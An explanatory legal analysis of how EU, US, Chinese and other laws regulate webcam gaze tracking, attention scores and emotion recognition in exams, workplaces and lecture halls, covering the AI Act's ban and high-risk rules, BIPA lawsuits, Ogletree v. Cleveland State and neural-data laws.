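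A billboard that reads emotions is legal, but since 2 August 2026 its operator has had to tell people that they are exposed to it, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. Using people's emotions to manipulate them in a seriously harmful way could break another of the Act's bans. A sign that estimates only age and sex, as the operator of the Toronto billboards said its signs did, would face lighter rules in the EU. The Commission's draft doesn't count age and gender as sensitive characteristics, so sorting people by them isn't high-risk. Companies that read viewers' expressions to test adverts would probably face the stricter high-risk rules, since the Commission classes software that follows players' faces and gaze to improve a video game as high-risk emotion recognition.

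### Is checking for eyes on the screen emotion recognition?

If the software reports that the employee who looked away from the screen for six seconds during her online test was bored, it has inferred an emotion, and her employer is breaking the law. Reporting that she was tired identifies a physical state, which the Act leaves out, and reporting that she looked away only describes a movement. The European Commission's closest example for workers is a television company that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, which the Commission doesn't consider emotion recognition. Software that only logs when a worker's eyes leave the screen is therefore probably outside the ban.

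A report that a worker was not paying attention is hard to classify. The case for calling it emotion recognition rests on the Commission's school example, which treats inferring students' "interest and attention" as banned. The Commission also lists monitoring learners' attention or engagement among the uses of emotion recognition, and its boredom example discusses boredom and lack of concentration together. The Act uses the same words for schools and workplaces, so if inferring attention is emotion recognition in a classroom, it should be at work too.

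On the other hand, the Act's examples of emotions are feelings such as anger, shame and amusement, whereas a person can be attentive in any mood. The school example concerns a school that uses "an emotion recognition AI system" to infer attention, so it may cover only systems that already infer emotions and leave open whether the ban covers a system that only measures gaze.

The most workable test is how the software reaches its result. A figure such as "eyes on screen for 82 per cent of the session" is only a total of measured movements. A classifier trained on observers' ratings of how engaged people looked is different, because the observers were partly judging interest and boredom from faces. Its score probably falls under the ban even if the vendor calls it attention. The Commission won't let a vendor avoid the ban by describing anger as an "angry attitude", and calling boredom "low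 attention" seems similar. Employers would also break the ban by measuring motivation or job satisfaction this way.

This distinction gives vendors a reason to sell cruder products. A company that removes its attention score and instead shows managers a timeline of every glance away from the screen may escape the ban, while the managers draw the same conclusions themselves with no better evidence than the software had. Workers may still find those conclusions easier to challenge without a score that looks like a scientific measurement.

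### Does suspecting a cheat mean inferring an intention?

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. If the ban also covers intentions, software that infers whether a student intends to cheat could be illegal.

The Commission and the Dutch authority read the two provisions together, so that the ban covers intentions as well as emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the ban seems to leave out intentions, since neither the article nor the recital that explains it mentions them. It adds that the Commission never defines an intention. One of the Commission's examples is a system that infers that a student is furious and about to become violent, which mixes a feeling with a prediction.

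Another of the Commission's examples shows that it takes the broad reading seriously. A supermarket or bank may use cameras to conclude that a customer is about to commit a robbery, if it doesn't track employees. That condition would be unnecessary if the ban could never apply to inferring a plan to rob. By the same reasoning, an employer couldn't use a webcam to guess from people's faces in meetings who intends to resign, an example the Forum gives.

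Some legal scholars would extend the ban to software that infers an intent to cheat. The strongest argument against them is that the Act lists software for detecting prohibited behaviour in tests as high-risk, which implies that institutions may use it. The Commission also says that tracking a student's gaze to detect unauthorised material isn't banned. The scholars' argument still has some merit, because detecting behaviour is different from inferring intention. Software can detect a phone or a second person without guessing what anyone intends, but a "suspicion level" calculated from glances and head movements comes closer to a guess about the student's purpose. Given the Commission's own broad reading of intentions, it is hard to see why such a score should be outside the ban. The Commission's exam example doesn't address these scores, since it mentions only eye tracking.

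### High-risk rules for exams

Systems that aren't banned may still be high-risk, which means they must meet extra requirements. The supplier must manage the system's risks, document how it works, test it, design it so that people can oversee it, and state its accuracy in the instructions. This could be useful for exam software, because a university could compare the stated accuracy with its own experience of false flags, though students wouldn't necessarily see the figure.

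Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, and point 3(d) covers systems that monitor and detect prohibited behaviour during tests. The European Commission's 2026 draft applies this to exams in a hall as well as online, as long as the test counts towards a grade. Software that checks homework for plagiarism isn't covered. A system stays high-risk even if a person decides who cheated, so its vendor must still meet the duties for high-risk systems.

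A vendor can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk and does only a limited job, such as preparing material for a human decision or improving work that a person has already finished. The draft applies this to an invigilator who notices a student repeatedly looking away from the screen and asks software to confirm or reject the suspicion. In the Commission's view, the software only improves work the invigilator has already done.

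That example is hard to defend. The software would partly be analysing the same glances that made the invigilator suspicious, so its agreement would add little independent evidence, yet its report could be what persuades a disciplinary panel. The exemption also never covers systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or behaviour. Italy's data-protection authority classed the analysis of students' behaviour in Bocconi's exam software as partly automated profiling. According to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance software, the draft also excludes any "improvement" that changes the outcome of a person's decision. On that reading, the exemption would not cover software whose results lead an invigilator to drop a suspicion.

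The exam rule may not cover the employee taking a compulsory course at her desk, because her employer isn't an educational institution. She would still be covered as a worker if the result counted towards her appraisal, since the draft treats training assessments that affect appraisal, promotion or continued employment as decisions about work.

### High-risk rules for workers

Point 4(b) of Annex III classifies systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. The Commission reads "monitor and evaluate" as "monitor or evaluate", so a system that watches workers without scoring them is also covered. Behaviour includes punctuality and following workplace rules. A webcam system like the one described in Teleperformance's staff documents would therefore be high-risk. So would a log that shows managers when workers' eyes are on the screen. Employers must tell workers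 and their representatives before using a high-risk system.

Under the draft, point 4(b) doesn't cover systems that alert only the worker. For example, a camera that beeps when a truck driver looks down isn't covered if nobody else receives the alert, but it is high-risk if it sends her manager a weekly distraction score. Fatigue isn't an emotion, but according to a footnote in the draft, a system that measures it to evaluate a worker's performance may be high-risk, while one that measures it purely for safety isn't.

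The draft also excludes from the high-risk category systems that an employer uses only for safety or to protect property and company assets. Sutherland could argue that this covers its software, which looks for phones and strangers near confidential data, but the argument would fail if team leaders also used the photographs to judge how people work. Protecting property would never justify software that reads workers' emotions.

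These rules matter more for lecturers than the ones on education. If a European university counted students' raised heads and used the figure to appraise the lecturer, it would be evaluating a worker's performance, so the system would be high-risk even if a court decided that counting heads doesn't infer students' emotions.

### When "engagement" is banned, high-risk or neither

Under paragraph 224 of the draft, platforms that support learning without giving grades, "track student engagement and progress" and report the results to teachers shouldn't count as high-risk. However, in its 2025 guidelines the Commission banned inferring students' interest and attention, which most people would have trouble telling apart from engagement. A vendor of classroom cameras could still take paragraph 224 as permission.

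The two documents can be reconciled. Engagement in paragraph 224 probably means logins, completed exercises and quiz results, which aren't biometric data. If the platform uses a webcam to estimate engagement from a student's eyes and face, the ban applies, and the draft confirms in its discussion of employment that a ban takes priority over a high-risk classification. But paragraph 224 doesn't distinguish between these kinds of data. The Commission's updated advice on AI for schools also warns that systems for monitoring behaviour or tracking students' progress may be high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. A sentence in the final guidelines limiting paragraph 224 to non-biometric data would remove much of the confusion.

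The Act has no middle category for ordinary lessons. The rule on tests doesn't apply to a lecture, and the rule on evaluating learning applies only when the result affects a grade or qualification. A camera system that monitors students during lectures without affecting their grades is therefore banned if it infers emotions and free of most of the Act's duties if it doesn't. Nothing the Commission has published so far settles whether a university that counts raised heads is inferring emotions.

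### Dates and enforcement

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards that companies need to prove compliance weren't ready. The Council of the EU approved the change, Regulation 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), on 29 June 2026 (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*). The rules for uses listed in Annex III, including exams and the monitoring of workers, now apply from 2 December 2027. The European Parliament reports that only one of the standards had appeared by October 2026.

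The postponement didn't affect the ban on inferring emotions. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that it didn't delay the duty to inform people about emotion recognition either. Until December 2027, though, the Act doesn't require vendors to state the accuracy of exam software they sell in the EU, and a student with a complaint has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

The guidelines on high-risk systems are also unfinished. The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the end of the consultation. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission expects to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Universities and employers therefore have to plan with examples that may still change, including the invigilator's exemption and paragraph 224.

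Breaking the ban on emotion recognition can cost a company up to 35 million euros or seven per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The rules on penalties have applied since August 2025, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, general enforcement started a year later. National authorities handle most of it. In November 2026, members of the AI Board, which brings EU countries together, compared their experiences with prohibited practices. The summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions no particular case. The clearest decision against scoring emotions at work remains Hungary's fine for Budapest Bank under the GDPR.

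Once the high-risk rules apply, some public institutions will also have to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for this assessment until 15 January 2027. A state university could use the assessment to consider whether it needs gaze flags at all.

### Stricter rules for platform workers

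EU countries and other EU laws can protect workers more strongly than the AI Act does. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who get their work through digital platforms, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers, including many who are formally self-employed. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state.

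This rule goes further than the AI Act. It isn't limited to biometric data, so a platform can't guess a courier's mood from her typed messages or her face. It also covers "psychological state", which is a broader term than "emotion". Concentration is easier to describe as a psychological state than as a feeling, so an attention score that might be allowed under the AI Act would be harder to defend here.

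The Directive's rule also has no exception for safety. A ride-hailing platform that wants to detect drowsy drivers would therefore have to argue that drowsiness is a physical state. The AI Act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state, but the Directive has no such passage. An in-car warning would be much easier to defend if it sent the platform no data about the driver's state.

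## How do the United States, China and other countries regulate it?

The United States has no federal law like the GDPR and no counterpart to the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools. Its strongest biometric rules come from individual states and mostly protect data that can identify someone. China's 2025 face recognition rules also focus on such data. Software that scores attention without identifying people can therefore fall outside the strictest rules in both countries, even when the employer or university already knows whose score it is.

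### Illinois and the "scan of face geometry"

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), passed in 2008, requires a private organisation to tell people in writing what biometric data it is collecting, why and for how long, and to get a signed release before collecting it. People can sue without proving any loss. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so an employer that recklessly scanned 200 workers could owe $1 million. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation, which could have meant enormous damages for anyone using a webcam that analyses 30 pictures a second. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one payment.

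Under BIPA, the Illinois law, an employee's release is valid even if signing it was a condition of the job, whereas the GDPR would normally treat such consent as invalid. BIPA therefore mainly penalizes employers who fail to complete the required paperwork.

BIPA protects "biometric identifiers", which Biometric Update lists as retina or iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. Eye movements are not on the list, so software that recognised people purely by how their eyes move, as Lohr and Komogortsev's network did, might fall outside BIPA, although the GDPR would class the same data as biometric.

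Camera-based gaze estimation comes closer to what the list covers because of its early steps. Many systems fit a face model to landmarks, which is a scan of face geometry in the ordinary sense of the words. A program that passes a crop of the head straight to a neural network, as FlexGaze does, may never measure face geometry in that sense. Measuring the width of the iris to work out distance is probably not an iris scan, since that term usually means recording the iris's pattern.

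A scan that can't identify anyone may fall outside Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a man sued because Facebook had made a "face signature" of him from photographs that his friends uploaded. The Ninth Circuit found that the signatures could not identify people and so were not covered. *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* (2024), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's reasoning that face scans, though listed in the law, are not covered "if they cannot identify a person". According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the court relied on a Facebook manager's statement that a signature is an abstract string of numbers that nobody can turn back into a face. The plaintiff's evidence that signatures could predict age and sex did not help him, and evidence that they could predict attention presumably would not have either.

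However, the decision doesn't bind Illinois courts, as Williams notes in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains*. It also leaves room to argue about what "identify" means, the question in the title of Ferrero's *Identifiable to Whom?* (2025). In a case about software that checked passport photographs, a federal judge in Illinois let customers sue the pharmacy chain CVS once they alleged that it also held their names and email addresses. By that reasoning, an employer with landmarks from a worker's face and her login name could identify her. If the face data alone must identify her, the employer would probably win.

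### How the lawsuits over exams and trucks ended

Students have sued universities over gaze data. ClassAction.org's *Lawsuit Claims DePaul's Respondus Remote Exam Proctoring Tool Infringed* describes a case against DePaul University in Chicago, whose complaint listed eye-monitoring and gaze-monitoring data alongside face recognition and keystroke patterns. Judge Robert Gettleman dismissed the case in November 2022 without deciding whether any of this data was biometric. Maatman, Riley and Karasik of the law firm Duane Morris explain that BIPA exempts financial institutions, and that DePaul counts as one under federal law because it takes part in federal student aid and offers loans. A federal court had already dismissed a similar suit against Bradley University on the same ground. That complaint also listed eye and gaze data, according to ClassAction.org's *Class Action Alleges Bradley University's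 Use of Respondus Proctoring Tool*.

BIPA also exempts state agencies, including most public universities. Illinois students therefore have little chance of suing their university under the act, whether it is public or private, but they can sue the company that makes the software. Students from Northwestern, Loyola and Bradley sued Respondus, seeking $5,000 for each intentional or reckless violation, according to the student newspaper The DePaulia. In 2023 Respondus agreed to pay $6.25 million, and Top Class Actions estimated that each person who claimed would get about $50. In its *BIPA Settlement*, Respondus denies breaking the law and says it settled to avoid years of litigation.

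Willkie's *Illinois judge approves $4.25 million class action settlement* (2025) reports on a suit by truck drivers against Lytx, a San Diego company whose cameras use AI to monitor drivers in their cabs. The drivers alleged that the cameras scanned their face geometry without proper notice or consent. The settlement pays drivers and may have encouraged other vendors to get signed consent, which costs far less than $4.25 million. But it leaves no ruling on whether tracking a driver's face and eyes counts as a scan under the law.

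### A webcam in a student's bedroom

In the United States, people can also challenge monitoring under the Constitution, at least when a public institution does it. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, including state universities. In *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (2022), a federal district court in Ohio applied the amendment to online exams.

Aaron Ogletree was studying chemistry at Cleveland State in the spring of 2021, when most classes were remote. He said health problems kept him from taking tests on campus. In January he objected to a line in a course syllabus that let staff ask students to show their surroundings, and the professor removed it three days later. On 17 February, about two hours before a test, the university's testing office emailed him that the proctor would check his surroundings after all. He replied that confidential tax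 documents were scattered around his work area and that he had no time to secure them. He lived with his mother and two siblings, and his bedroom was the only suitable place to take the test. When the proctor asked, he panned his camera around the room for between ten seconds and a minute. Other students in the exam could see the scan, and a vendor kept the recording.

Cleveland State argued that the room scan wasn't a search because scans were routine and other students accepted them. Judge J. Philip Calabrese disagreed. He reasoned that a student's privacy at home doesn't depend on whether other people object, and that the scans show places nobody could otherwise see without a warrant or an invitation. The university also relied on *Wyman v. James*, a 1971 case in which the Supreme Court held that a caseworker's visit to a welfare recipient's home was not a search, because the recipient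 could refuse and lose only the benefit. Calabrese thought the exam was different because the welfare rule applied to every recipient, while Cleveland State left scans to the discretion of professors and proctors, and it was unclear what would happen to a student who refused.

He then weighed four things to decide whether the search was reasonable:

- The privacy interest was strong, because the home is at the core of the amendment's protection.
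- The intrusion was short, and Ogletree controlled the camera, but he had little notice and few alternatives, and other students could watch.
- The university had a legitimate interest in honest exams.
- It offered little evidence that scans worked. Students didn't have to stay on camera for the whole exam, so they could look at a phone in another room.

Ogletree's interest outweighed the university's. In an amended ruling that December, Calabrese barred Cleveland State from scanning Ogletree's room unless it offered a reasonable alternative or he expressly consented. The order protected only Ogletree because no other student had objected. He received no damages because states are immune from them in such cases. The university had told other students to accept the scans or give up remotely proctored exams, according to Privacy International's *Ohio teen wins lawsuit over bedroom surveillance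 in remote exams*.

No court has to follow the ruling, though judges may still find its reasoning persuasive. Both sides appealed, and the docket on PacerMonitor shows that the appeals court case ended in December 2023. Benne reports in *The Constitution and Online Exams* that the decision no longer stands, for procedural reasons. Even when it stood, it did not protect students at private universities, as Robinson points out.

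The case also concerned a scan of the room, not the student's eyes. Ogletree himself argued that universities didn't need scans because they could use software that detects suspicious movement, and the judge agreed that other safeguards would serve the same purpose. Robinson reads this as leaving open the possibility of using such software. A university could therefore cite the case in favour of gaze flags. A student could respond with the fourth factor, since Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters in the Dutch test. She could also point out that a webcam that records her for an hour shows the bedroom behind her.

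The judge did not analyse whether Ogletree had consented by picking up the camera. Benne argues that courts should consider the unequal power of teachers and students, and should require that the student knew she could refuse. That would bring American law closer to the European position. Public employees would find it harder than students to win such a case, because courts let the realities of the workplace limit how much privacy an employee can expect.

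### Neural-data laws and the MIND Act

State laws protecting "neural data" probably do not cover attention scores from a webcam. The law firm Alston & Bird lists California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana as having such laws. All four are based on measurements of the nervous system, whereas a webcam measures the position of the eye.

| State | What counts as neural data | Does it reach a mental state inferred from filmed eye movements? |
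|---|---|---|
| California | Measurements of the central or peripheral nervous system | No, because the law excludes anything inferred from non-neural information |
| Colorado | Similar, but only if used or intended for identification | Hardly, because an attention score isn't meant to identify anyone |
| Connecticut (since July 2026) | Measurements of the central nervous system only | No, because the nerves that move the eyes are outside this definition |
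| Montana | Measurements of either system | No, because the law excludes downstream effects such as pupil dilation and movement |

California and Montana anticipated and rejected arguments like the claim that gaze tracking is covered because filming the eye records the activity of the peripheral nerves that move it. As a result, a headset that estimated a worker's concentration from electrodes on her scalp could fall under these laws, while a webcam that produced the same score from her gaze would not. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect brain recordings, which may reveal much more as the technology improves, but it makes little sense if the aim is to protect people's states of mind.

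A bill in Congress would address this gap, but only by requiring a study. Senators Schumer, Cantwell and Markey introduced the *MIND Act* in September 2025. It covers neural data and "other related data", meaning biometric, physiological or behavioural information that someone can use to infer cognitive, emotional or psychological states. It lists eye-tracking patterns as an example, and an attention score fits the definition closely.

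The bill would not give people a right to refuse monitoring or to sue. It would order the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to report within a year on what rules are needed, with $10 million for the work. The report would have to cover hiring, workplace surveillance and schools, and recommend uses to prohibit even where people consent. Federal agencies would later have to follow binding guidance on buying and using such technology. The bill's strongest provision, a ban on purchases that violate the guidance, mentions only neural data, so it would not cover eye tracking. PolicySoup's tracker page *MIND Act of 2025* showed the bill still in committee in mid-2026, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

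### American rules on monitoring workers and applicants

Some current laws apply to gaze software whether or not it identifies people, but most only require notice or consent. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants when AI will analyse their video interviews, explain what characteristics it assesses, and get their consent. New York has required notice of electronic monitoring since 2022. But a Maine law that took effect in 2026 generally bars employers from audiovisual monitoring in a worker's home, unless the job requires it.

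California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, come closest to addressing inferred attention. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated processing to infer a worker's or student's performance, reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, which would seem to include scoring engagement from a webcam. The regulations cover larger for-profit businesses, so they don't apply to most universities, and a worker can't sue if her employer skips the assessment.

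The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 may matter more for interviews. It bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which it defines to include similar devices used to give an opinion on someone's honesty. Software that flags a candidate's eye movements to a recruiter as possible cheating comes close to that definition. The Massachusetts applicant who sued CVS over his HireVue interview relied on his state's lie-detector law. A federal judge allowed the case to proceed in February 2024, and the parties later settled.

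Stronger proposals have mostly failed or stalled. In 2025, California's legislature passed the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 7), which would have required notice and human review when employers rely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were too broad. Another California bill, AB 1221, would have banned workplace surveillance tools that use emotion recognition, but it stalled in committee the same year. IAPP's *US federal privacy legislation tracker* lists a 2025 Senate bill that would make digital labour platforms tell workers about electronic monitoring. It has not become law, and neither it nor the California bills would have banned measuring where a worker looks.

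### China's rules and the unidentified student

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles the GDPR. It covers information about any identifiable person and gives extra protection to sensitive information, which includes biometric data and all information about children under 14. To process sensitive information, an organisation must have a specific purpose and a sufficient need. If it relies on consent, it must ask for it separately.

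China's Cyberspace Administration and Ministry of Public Security added rules on face recognition that took effect on 1 June 2025. Organisations must assess the effects on people before using it, generally keep face data on the recognition device, and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. They cannot make face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose, and they must offer a reasonable alternative, such as a card or a signature, to anyone who refuses. They need a parent's consent for children under 14.

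The 2025 rules define face recognition as technology that uses facial information to identify an individual. Counting faces or raised heads doesn't identify anyone, so the rules probably don't apply to a university that uses its cameras only for this.

Turning on another function can bring the same cameras under the rules. China Newsweek reports that the tender for Nanjing University's classrooms also asked for automatic roll calls. If these matched faces to names, the university would have to offer students another way to register, though it would not have to offer an alternative to measuring the heads-up rate.

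The ordinary personal-information law still applies to the video, since the university can recognise its own students in it. One article that may be especially useful to students requires cameras in public places to be necessary for public security. The operator may not use the images for anything else without each person's separate consent. The article covers equipment that only collects images, so a university can't avoid it by promising not to identify anyone. It is unclear whether a lecture hall counts as a public place, because it is open to hundreds of people but usually only to those enrolled.

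In a 2021 interpretation, China's Supreme People's Court said that unlawfully using face recognition to verify, identify or analyse faces in business premises and public places violates people's rights. "Analyse" goes beyond identification and could include judging attention, but only if the software counts as face recognition.

These texts don't forbid universities from inferring attention from a raised head. Students would have to argue that the measurement is unnecessary, and the software's errors with note-taking would support their case. They can make such arguments in court. In 2020 a court in Hangzhou ordered a wildlife park to delete the facial data of Guo Bing, a law lecturer who had objected to its new entry system. Under the 2021 law, an organisation that harms someone by mishandling personal information must pay damages unless it can prove that it wasn't at fault. The same burden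 of proof decided the São Paulo metro case.

### South Korea, Britain and Canada

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, including those that evaluate job applicants or school pupils, but does not ban emotion recognition. Companies offering high-impact systems must explain the systems' results and provide for human oversight. Gaze software that scores job interviews could be high-impact, but a camera that counts raised heads in a university probably would not be, because the education category does not extend beyond secondary school.

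Britain regulates inferred attention through its general data-protection law. In October 2022 the ICO warned organisations against emotion analysis and listed gaze tracking among its data sources. A deputy commissioner said he had not yet seen any emotion-analysis technology meet data-protection requirements. The warning is not a ban, so an employer could still try to show that its system complies. Since February 2026 British law has also given organisations more freedom to make important decisions by software alone, provided that people can contest them and ask for human intervention. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, but, as under the GDPR, ordinary gaze data seldom count as sensitive.

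The Canadian province of Quebec has a rule that fits attention monitoring better than the laws applied in the Cadillac Fairview case. Since September 2023, a business there that collects personal information with technology able to profile people must tell them about the technology and how to activate the profiling. Profiling includes assessing someone's work performance, interests or behaviour, and it doesn't require recognising a face. If a business harms a worker by infringing her rights deliberately or through gross fault, she can claim at least 1,000 Canadian dollars in punitive damages.

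### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It is mainly about devices that read or alter the brain, but it also covers other data that can reveal mental states, such as eye movements. It also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. It goes further than the American state laws on both points.

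A UNESCO recommendation doesn't bind governments, although UNESCO expects them to report what they have done about it. The United States has announced that it will leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. The recommendation will probably matter most as a model for countries that have not yet written a neural-data law and must decide whether the law should cover what a camera can infer.

| Rule | Who is protected | Must the data identify someone? | Is inferred attention covered? | Who can sue? |
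|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois BIPA | People scanned by private organisations, with exemptions for many universities | Yes, according to *Zellmer*, but disputed | Not as such | The person scanned |
| US Fourth Amendment | People searched by public bodies | No | Unsettled | The person searched |
| California's privacy regulations | Consumers, workers and students dealing with larger businesses | No, but they must relate to an identifiable person | Yes, through a risk assessment | The state, not the worker |
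| US state neural-data laws | Mainly consumers, and workers in California | Only in Colorado | Not when a camera is the source | The state |
| MIND Act (pending bill) | Nobody yet | No | Yes, as a subject of study | Nobody |
| China's 2025 face-recognition rules | People whose faces are used to identify them | Yes | No | Regulators enforce them, and individuals can sue under the general law |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | Any identifiable person | Only for the extra protection of biometric data | Yes, as ordinary personal information | Individuals, prosecutors and some consumer groups |
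| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Job applicants and school pupils, among others | No | Only if it feeds into an evaluation | The government enforces it |
| UK data-protection law | Any identifiable person | Only for the extra protection of biometric data | Yes, as ordinary personal data | Individuals, and the ICO can fine |
| Quebec's private-sector privacy law | Anyone a business profiles | No, but they must relate to an identifiable person | Yes, as profiling | Individuals, and the regulator can fine |
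| UNESCO recommendation | Nobody directly | No | Yes, in principle | Nobody |
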